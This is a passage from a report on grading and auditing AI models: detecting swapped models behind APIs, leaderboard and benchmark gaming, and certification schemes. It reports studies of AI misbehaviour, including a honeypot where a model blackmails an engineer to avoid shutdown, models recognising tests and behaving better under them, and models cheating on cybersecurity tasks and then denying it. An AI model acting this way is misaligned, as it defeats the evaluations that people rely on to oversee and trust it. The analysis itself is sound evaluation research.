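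Passing the identity test didn't guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own endpoint. A substitute can also score close to the real model on some tests. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" appeared to be the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two points of the real GPT-4o mini on difficult science questions, but 3% to the real model's 14% on competition mathematics. An auditor therefore needs to check both identity and performance.

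Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by its answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. They keep the questions that the genuine model answers the same way every time. Wrong answers are useful too, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. Among 16 models, they detected all 155 substitutions that they thought could profit a provider, and had no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine endpoints. With so few tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. Once the questions exist, an audit costs $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

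Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of the seven sold Claude models. They also found seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and flagged the cheaper version on five but the more expensive version on only one. Price therefore seems to work as a rough grade.

Other tests are cheaper still. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests for a single word or number, such as a random number between 1 and 100, because models differ in which answers they give most often. With about 120 answers, the test wrongly flags 10.6% of genuine models and misses 10.6% of substituted ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 multiple-choice requests, which together cost less than five cents for each model priced. Cost therefore doesn't justify limiting audits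 of an endpoint to once a year.

### Sending a quarter of requests to a cheaper model

A provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model and still meet a grade. Suppose the grade requires 85% accuracy, and the provider has a model that scores 90% and a cheaper one that scores 70%. As with mixed grain, the overall score is a weighted average. If the provider sends a share s of requests to the cheaper model, the average is 90 − 20s, so it can send up to a quarter of them there. If the cheaper model costs a fifth as much to run, sending it a quarter of requests saves 20% of the running costs.

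No accuracy test can stop this, because the service meets the grade, even though the provider is cheating customers who ordered the better model by name. The mixture is also worse for long jobs. If errors are independent, the chance of ten correct answers in a row falls from 35% to 20%.

Identity tests can detect the mixture, but each request provides less evidence because most of the answers are genuine. Suppose half of the cheaper model's answers contain something the better model would never write. If the provider reroutes a quarter of requests, one answer in eight reveals the substitution, and an auditor needs 23 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it reroutes 5%, the auditor needs 119. But if the better model sometimes writes such things too, the auditor has to detect a small rise in their frequency. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026)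 shows that the number of requests needed then grows with the inverse square of the rerouted share, so halving the share makes the audit about four times as long.

Their own test, IRIS, consists of requests for random numbers and strings. When 30% of 80 requests were rerouted to another model, it detected the mixture 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, mostly close relatives, because the two models' answers were too similar.

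Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the 25% case in *API-TAIL*. They run the advertised model on their own computer and score how unlikely it would be to write each of the endpoint's answers. A change of temperature shifts all the scores together, so they adjust for that and then count the answers that still look odd. The table gives their detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 ordinary requests.

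| Substitute | 5% rerouted | 10% rerouted | 25% rerouted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An auditor would usually catch the provider in the example, unless the cheaper model was the previous release. The result then depended heavily on who was serving the older model, and doubling the number of requests didn't help in the worst case.

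Other tests are worse at detecting partial rerouting. Fang and colleagues' test reaches 95% detection only once the provider reroutes 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. Wang and colleagues' test uses 1,000 requests and still misses a provider that reroutes half of its traffic.

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They therefore use real users' questions and ask each one only once, which is much harder to spot than a hundred identical requests for a random number.

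### Honest providers falsely accused

Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five small models unchanged and altered only the hidden instructions. Adding a single blank space caused model equality testing to flag three of the five. Across three different instructions, it wrongly flagged the model in 10 of 15 trials, and the test by Zhu and colleagues did so in eight. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints flagged in 2024 may therefore have been running Meta's weights with added instructions.

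Wang and colleagues' own test had one false alarm in the same 15 trials. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Hidden instructions change a model's wording more than they change this choice. But the test is weak at detecting partial rerouting, so auditors may need one test to confirm a complete swap and a more sensitive one to find mixtures.

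Mei and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing each endpoint with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model instead of one. Their false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 ordinary endpoints, but at least 79% at an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions.

Even a 7% false-positive rate could cause many false accusations. Suppose one endpoint in ten is dishonest, and a test detects 95% of those. Among 1,000 endpoints, it would flag 95 dishonest ones and 63 honest ones, so about 40% of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test wouldn't clear an honest endpoint if hidden instructions had caused the flag, because they would probably cause it again.

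The published rates also depend on who measured them. Fang and colleagues got false alarms from IRIS in four of 16 tests (25%), far more than the 1.7% its inventors reported. In nearly every comparison, the researchers' own test performs best, so the field could use a neutral trial.

A very sensitive test can also find differences between providers that serve the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of such providers. If nearly every provider differs from every other, a grader needs a tolerance, as USDA has for cotton, and should base it on differences that affect customers' work. Until that tolerance exists, an auditor should report that an endpoint "differs from the reference", since, as Miao and colleagues point out, the answers alone can't show whether substitution is the cause.

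### Closed models and silent updates

Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, so auditors have to use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. This works for checking resellers. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own service and found no differences. But if the developer compresses the model on its own endpoint, the reference changes too.

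Customers can still compare this month's answers with last month's. A difference would show that something had changed, though not whether the answers had become worse.

Version pinning reduces the risk of silent updates. The customer requests a model by a dated name instead of one ending in "latest", which the provider can point to new weights at any time. Bruckner left "latest" names out of a survey of 165 models because they don't refer to a single stable model. But customers who use a dated name still rely on the provider's promise not to change the model, and that promise may not cover filters and hidden instructions.

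### Checks by developers and by hardware

Developers are well placed to check the providers that serve their models, because they have the genuine weights and know the intended settings. They could at least publish those settings. If Mei and colleagues hadn't allowed for penalties on repeated words, the Qwen developer's own endpoint would have failed 27% of their short-answer audits. But a developer often competes with the providers it would judge, so it shouldn't be the only checker.

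Hardware attestation would replace the statistical tests with a signed record. A secure chip computes a checksum of the weights and software the provider has loaded, and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. The customer compares this checksum with the one on the certificate. This could work for closed models too, because a checksum doesn't reveal the weights. It could also expose a provider that rerouted just 1% of requests, but only if every answer comes with proof that the attested machine produced it. Without that proof, the provider could run the certified model on the attested machine and send customers answers from a different one.

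Customers would still have to trust the chip's maker. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would remove that need, but Gao and colleagues cite a method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Attestation is more practical, but only the provider can install it. A grader could require attestation for the top grades and audit other providers by buying answers through ordinary customer accounts.

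## Observed gaming of AI tests

Even when a provider serves exactly the model that a grader tested, the grade can overstate how capable or safe the model is. A developer may test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. It may also train the model on the test questions or on very similar ones. The model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

### Choosing which version to test

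Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and a model with an 11-point lead about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels and could keep disappointing results private. For early 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. This is a form of ratings shopping in which all the ratings come from one rater.

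The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one passage of their paper puts the gain at about 50 points for testing 20 versions and another puts it at about 100 points for testing only ten, which can't both be right. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this disappears as new votes come in.

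The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. Luck alone would typically put each score off by about 6 points, so the highest score would be about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, the versions must really differ, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Picking the best of those is partly a legitimate way to find a better model, as LMArena says, but it finds the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be what a buyer needs.

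Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model to LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the gap was within the margin of error, but that also means luck can move a model several places up the list. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Neither side was neutral, since LMArena was defending its own leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

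Llama 4 is a clearer case. The Decoder reports that Meta admitted using a version optimised for the benchmark, and that the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it. The optimised version was in effect a submitted sample, one that the seller provides for grading.

Arena's rules are now stricter. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model if the public version differs. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Those new votes should remove most of the luck from the score.

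But developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena sends those results only to them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and cap the number of versions, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. Without those rules, a developer can keep choosing the version Arena's voters prefer. More votes from the same kind of people won't show whether that version is worse at other work.

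### Training on the test

Contamination means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and people post test questions online. Contamination may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, but the newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder.

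A grader can check whether fresh questions are harder than the originals by testing an older model, trained before anyone published the original questions. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the original questions and 80% on the fresh set, while the older model scores 60% on both. The fresh questions are apparently no harder, so contamination is the most likely reason for the new model's drop. With 500 questions in each set, a 10-point drop is more than four times its standard error.

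A developer can raise a model's score by training it on data that resembles a test, even without the actual questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model several times with the same total amount of data, varying how much of it came from Arena. When the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain might have been smaller with human voters. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

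The best evidence on safety tests comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in "honeypots", made-up situations that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting the temptation.

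| Training | Misbehaviour in the honeypot tests |
| --- | --- |
| None of this kind | 22% |
| Examples of resisting | 15% |
| Examples that also gave good ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |

The model seemed to have become much safer, but separate automated audits covering other situations showed no such improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

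They then tried different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These lowered the honeypot score just as far with 1/28 as much training data, and the model trained on them did best on the audits. A buyer who saw only the honeypot scores couldn't have told the two models apart. The audits were automated and the models are now old, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current models.

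Training to a test isn't always a problem. A farmer who screens out broken kernels to get a better grade has cleaner corn. Kutasov and colleagues think it's sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as one known jailbreak, and the same probably applies to refusing plainly forbidden requests. The honeypots were different because Anthropic was using a few situations to judge how the model would behave in many others. A grade factor is harder to game this way when the test covers most of what the buyer wants.

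### Models that recognise a test

An AI model reads the test it is given and may work out that it is being tested, whereas in grain inspection only people, such as elevator owners, know about the inspection. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model then behaves differently.

Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Others leave no written sign, but researchers can look for one in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. These are some of the figures from 2026:

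| Model | Tests | What testers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits | Awareness of a test affected a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits | Same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | Same | 43% |
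| Claude Mythos 5.2 | One AI Security Institute test | Considered whether it was in a test | 96% |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The next four come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 (the developer's report on testing the model), as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The last comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report on the institute's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Only the four audit figures are comparable with one another. The 96% would include runs in which the model wonders whether it is in a test, decides that it isn't, and carries on as usual.

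cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A grader would need to know exactly that. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs. If it recognised 43% of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate in real use would be 1 / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it recognised 96% of them, the rate would be 25%. These are worst cases, but no sensible grade limit could allow for a range that wide.

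*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared how often models took a tempting but improper shortcut with and without a line in the task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, having spent a couple of days on it and tested a single task. The experiment also told models about the test, which is different from letting them guess.

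On the same author's benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%. But peralice has the impression that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often on less obvious tasks. If that's right, a grade based on the traps would mostly reward Fable 5.2 for spotting them.

Models from companies other than Anthropic are also affected. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Chow reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026). Neo Research, the lab that made that finding, observed this awareness in several models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro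 (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

Models can also distort capability scores by cheating. The AI Security Institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The institute treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Agents in a July 2026 evaluation also tried to find out how it was scored.

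### Defences and what they cost

Secret questions that change regularly are a good defence against contamination, but they don't stay secret for long. When a grader tests a model through an endpoint, every question passes through the provider's computers. Singh and colleagues note that developers who host their own models receive every prompt that Arena's users send to those models. A grader can safely reuse secret questions only on models it runs itself. For other models, a pool of 5,000 questions lasts for ten tests of 500 before somebody has to write and check more. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key.

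New questions do not prevent training to the test if they are the same kind as the old ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained their model on situations similar to the honeypots, and its score on the honeypots still fell to about 1%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about Arena, where users write new prompts every day but models can still overfit to the popular subjects and formats. A grader would also have to change the kinds of situation, which would make grades harder to compare from year to year.

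Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts stop a developer from preparing a special version for the grader, and repeating them can catch a developer that switches to a different version after the test. Question-and-answer tests are cheap to run this way. Testing an agent costs more because the grader has to build a convincing workplace with plausible emails, files and software. Small inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested, even if the developer suspects nothing.

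A convincing test is possible, at least for routine work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether four models could distinguish AISI's simulated coding sessions from records of real ones, and all four did little better than chance. But they were older models, such as GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the sessions were ordinary coding tasks. It's hard to make a test built around a dramatic temptation look like ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology says Mythos Preview was most aware of being tested in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

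Sampling from real use avoids this problem, because there is no test for the model to recognise. It is the closest equivalent to taking grain from the moving stream. But a grader would need customers' records, which customers may have good reasons to refuse. The provider would also have to hand over a random sample rather than choose which records to share. Serious failures are rare enough that the grader might have to search millions of records, and any failure it found would already have affected someone.

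Automated monitors do most of this searching, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening. Real-use samples are therefore better for estimating common faults than for ruling out rare, well-hidden ones.

Reading a model's internal states can reveal awareness of being tested that does not appear in its output. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also describes attempts to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test. If the model then misbehaves more, the original test made it look too good. But the intervention may disturb other parts of the model's thinking, and a second AI model often has to interpret the internal readings. Anthropic's risk report includes among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company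 believes.

Access is the bigger obstacle to a public grade. An outsider can't read a closed model's internal states without the developer's help. In the case study, the AI Security Institute couldn't even see GPT-5's full written reasoning, though it could see the Claude models'. An independent grader would have to require this access before grading any model's behaviour.

Without it, a grader could still copy peralice's experiment by running each test with and without a line saying it is a test, and publishing both results. This would double the cost of testing. A large gap should count against the model. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it is in a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

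## Grades and certificates already issued for AI

Several bodies already issue grades or certificates for AI, and they differ most in what they assess. MLCommons grades products, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. A Chinese national standard sets a pass mark for models behind public services. It took effect in November 2025, and the research centre CSET has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and AIUC-1 covers AI agents.

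| Scheme | What it grades | Scale | Evidence | Grader | Who pays | After a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate | A chat system, with any filters | Five grades | Answers to 12,000 secret prompts | MLCommons, using AI judges | MLCommons and sponsors | A low public grade |
| Chinese standard | A model's unfiltered output | Pass at 90% | A sample of answers | The provider or an outside tester | The provider, for its own tests | Possible trouble registering the service |
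| AI Safety Index | A company | A+ to F | Public documents and a survey | Seven experts | A non-profit | Bad publicity |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures | Pass or fail | Records and interviews | A certification body | The company | No certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | Pass or fail | An audit and technical tests | An outside auditor | The company | No certificate |

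### AILuminate's moving limits

AILuminate's safety test has 1,000 secret prompts for each of its 12 hazards. Developers can practise on a second set drawn at random from the same pool, and MLCommons keeps more prompts in reserve to replace old ones. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the prompts imitate two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks outright for something harmful, and the other knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

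The grade depends on the violation rate and, for four of the five grades, on a reference system. The reference system is the second-best performer among small open-weight models, which MLCommons originally defined as those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

| Grade | Violation rate | Example, if the reference's rate is 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
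| Very Good | Up to half the reference's rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

The 5% limit on damaged kernels in No. 2 corn has stayed the same for decades, but AILuminate's limits move whenever a safer small model appears. If the reference's rate of forbidden answers fell from 2% to 1%, an unchanged model with a 2% rate would drop from Good to Fair.

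MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Two versions of Claude 3.5 got Very Good, and GPT-4o got Good. Two Mistral models got Fair on their own but Good with a filter on their output, which is a good reason to grade the whole system instead of just the weights.

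The grades are also sensitive to changes in the reference. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, got Very Good, so its violation rate was at most half the reference's. If another company had released a small model as safe as Gemma, the reference's rate would have fallen by at least half. Any model graded Good whose rate was more than three-quarters of the old reference's would then have dropped to Fair or lower.

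Ghosh and colleagues want the scale to become stricter as small models improve. That suits developers who want a target, but it's awkward for buyers, because a three-year contract for "a model graded Good" would require something different each year unless it named a version of the test and a fixed reference.

MLCommons can also change which models count as small. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five grades for resistance to attack but raises the size limit to 31 billion parameters. Only three of the eight models tested were within that limit, so nearly all the grade limits depended on whichever of the three came second in the test without attacks.

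Ghosh and colleagues also justify relative grades on the grounds that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the reference as on the model. This helps less than it might seem, because false alarms push every model's result towards the reference's. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 1% and the reference's is 2%, so the model should be graded Very Good. If the judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, it will measure 2.9% and 3.8%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and the model gets only Good. The same errors would lift a model with a true rate of 6% from Poor to Fair.

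They also make the top grade very hard to reach. An Excellent grade allows 12 violations in 12,000 answers, but a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable answers would report about 24 violations for a perfect model. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their judge has a high false-alarm rate because they designed it to miss as few violations as possible. They also acknowledge that a model's margin of error can cover several grades.

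The judge's error rates in the jailbreak benchmark don't fit the benchmark's overall result. On answers that people had also marked, the judge flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones and missed 16.4% of the violations. At that rate it would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were acceptable, yet the overall violation rate under attack was only 18.65%. The marked answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the rest, or different in some other way, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the grades. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results for individual hazards because they can't yet give proper margins of error.

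MLCommons has sensible rules against cheating. A company that advertises a grade must sell the system with the same weights, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested. Anyone who breaks the rules, even by accident, risks a permanent ban. But MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to check this, and the penalty matters only to companies that want the grade.

The organisation isn't fully independent of the companies it grades, either. Staff from Google and Meta helped write the benchmark, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Outsiders can at least examine the benchmark's known weaknesses, because *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes problems in the 2024 version that would have given people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate,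 and many more problems emerged over the following months.

### China's 90% pass mark

The Chinese standard requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's output to contain none of 31 listed safety risks. If the sample were 1,000 random answers, a model whose true rate of answers without these risks is 92% would pass about 99% of the time, and one whose true rate is 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. A sample of that size would therefore be large enough to apply the requirement fairly.

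The Chinese standard's 10% limit on failed answers isn't comparable with AILuminate's 0.1%, because a model's failure rate depends on how provocative the questions are and what counts as a failure. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a foreign buyer may define a risky answer differently.

The limit applies to what the model writes before any further processing. A service with good filters could therefore be safer than its model's score indicates. AILuminate grades the filtered system, which is closer to what customers receive.

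The standard also requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content. They must answer all others, so a model can't comply by refusing everything.

Providers must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This is a bit like inspecting a farmer's seed as well as the corn. Testing the data may help, but clean training data doesn't guarantee acceptable answers.

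Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so this scheme also gave the companies it grades a part in setting the limits. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, although it is meant to support the registration of AI services with the authorities. CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

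### Marks for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in an index. In the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Seven experts graded the companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the results across domains.

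The companies don't pay for their marks, which avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted grain inspection. But the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experts agreed. How closely they agreed matters when a company's average is near a grade boundary. Anthropic averaged 2.66 and would have reached the 2.7 needed for a B- if two experts had each marked it one full letter higher in a single domain.

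Averaging also hides weak areas. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparation for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Under the corn inspectors' worst-factor rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would have got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

The index contains very little information about any one model. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Others cover whistleblowing policies, military work and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral came last, but that wouldn't help a buyer choose between a Mistral model with a filter and the same model without one, even though the filter made a full grade's difference in AILuminate.

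A company that depends on one developer for years might still find the index useful, because it covers things that no test of a current model would reveal. For example, it records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. However, the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves, and it admits that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

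### Certificates for procedures and agents

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. An outside body checks whether the organisation meets these requirements and issues a certificate if it does. MLCommons (2026) points out that the standard doesn't specify measurements that would show whether a particular model's risks are acceptable. A certified organisation could therefore still have a model with unacceptable risks.

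MLCommons has an interest in saying this because it wants to supply the missing measurements, but the point is correct. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's model had ten times the violation rate of the other's.

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. It is closer to a product grade than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it includes tests of the agent as well as a review of the certified company's controls. The result is pass or fail, so a buyer can use it to rule out uncertified agents but not to choose between certified ones.

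In February 2026 MLCommons announced a programme that would connect the two approaches. The programme would offer developers practice and official tests, and turn the official results into a risk label that managers and procurement staff can understand. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm support it. If developers pay for testing, MLCommons will need to show that a developer can't get a better label by threatening to leave.

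### Auditing the leading developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits more like those of company accounts. Independent experts would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the law, industry practice and its own policies. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would apply to companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and would include models that companies use only internally.

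The proposal has four assurance levels, which state how much confidence people can have in an audit's conclusions:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a review of risks across the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
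- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

An assurance level describes how much buyers can trust an audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. A level 2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are terrible, and buyers should trust that finding more than a favourable one from a level 1 audit. The difference between levels is more like the difference between official and submitted grain samples than between No. 1 and No. 2 corn. An AI certificate should probably state both a grade and an assurance level.

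Auditors would need access to the company's staff, the inside of the model, training records, and records of how the company uses its computers. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. This access would also let auditors look for signs that a model recognises tests.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they change. Slow-changing things like safety culture would get periodic reviews, a new model or serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the endpoint continuously.

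To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They regard it as a risk that audited companies pay their auditors, and they call for urgent work on alternatives.

The Gujarat trial suggests that this work should come before audits become widespread. An auditor with a standard contract still wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose something like the trial's back-checks, with separate funding for people to assess the quality of audits. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Random assignment and a common fund would strengthen these safeguards. Some of the co-authors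 work for organisations that evaluate models or insure AI and would probably gain business from the proposal, but those organisations also have much of the relevant expertise.

### Are these really standards?

Abdu and Jacobs's *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026) objects to treating AI evaluations as if they were standards. A standard in the usual sense is an agreed way of doing something technical. Experts develop it, people with different interests have a say, and often a recognised body approves it. Evaluators then test whether a product meets it. They argue that in AI, the evaluations have come first and taken the place of the agreement.

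New benchmarks appear constantly, and there is no agreement on which to use for what, so developers can pick the ones that suit them. Abdu and Jacobs also think the word "standard" makes AI companies look like experts on everything they test for. OpenAI, for example, presents its evaluations as evidence of leadership on child safety, bias and elections. What counts as harm in those areas is partly a political question, and knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to settle it.

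The history of commodity grades mostly supports the view that a grade's authority depends on agreement as much as on measurement. The cotton trade agreed on its boxes of reference samples long before USDA had machines that could match them. Corn grades also depend on this kind of agreement as much as on the sieve used to test the grain.

MLCommons has a reasonable reply. It is helping ISO, the international standards body, develop a series of standards for testing AI, and it thinks ISO should agree on broad guidelines while benchmarks put them into practice and change as quickly as the technology does. AILuminate also has a written standard that defines a violation separately from the prompts and the judge, so Abdu and Jacobs' description fits it less well than it fits a company's in-house test.

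But the reply answers only part of the objection, because although AILuminate's working group was open to everyone, most of its members were researchers and engineers. They wrote the first version around American norms and held no public comment period, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. MLCommons has since chosen a Stanford psychiatry group to study answers about suicide that ordinary reviewers might misjudge, and child-safety experts have advised on how to publish the jailbreak results. Giving such specialists a vote on the limits, as cotton spinners have, would answer more of the objection.

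MLCommons also cites safety ratings for new cars. In one large market, the share of cars with five stars rose from almost zero to over 86%. This is decent evidence that manufacturers respond to ratings, but it doesn't show how many lives the ratings saved.

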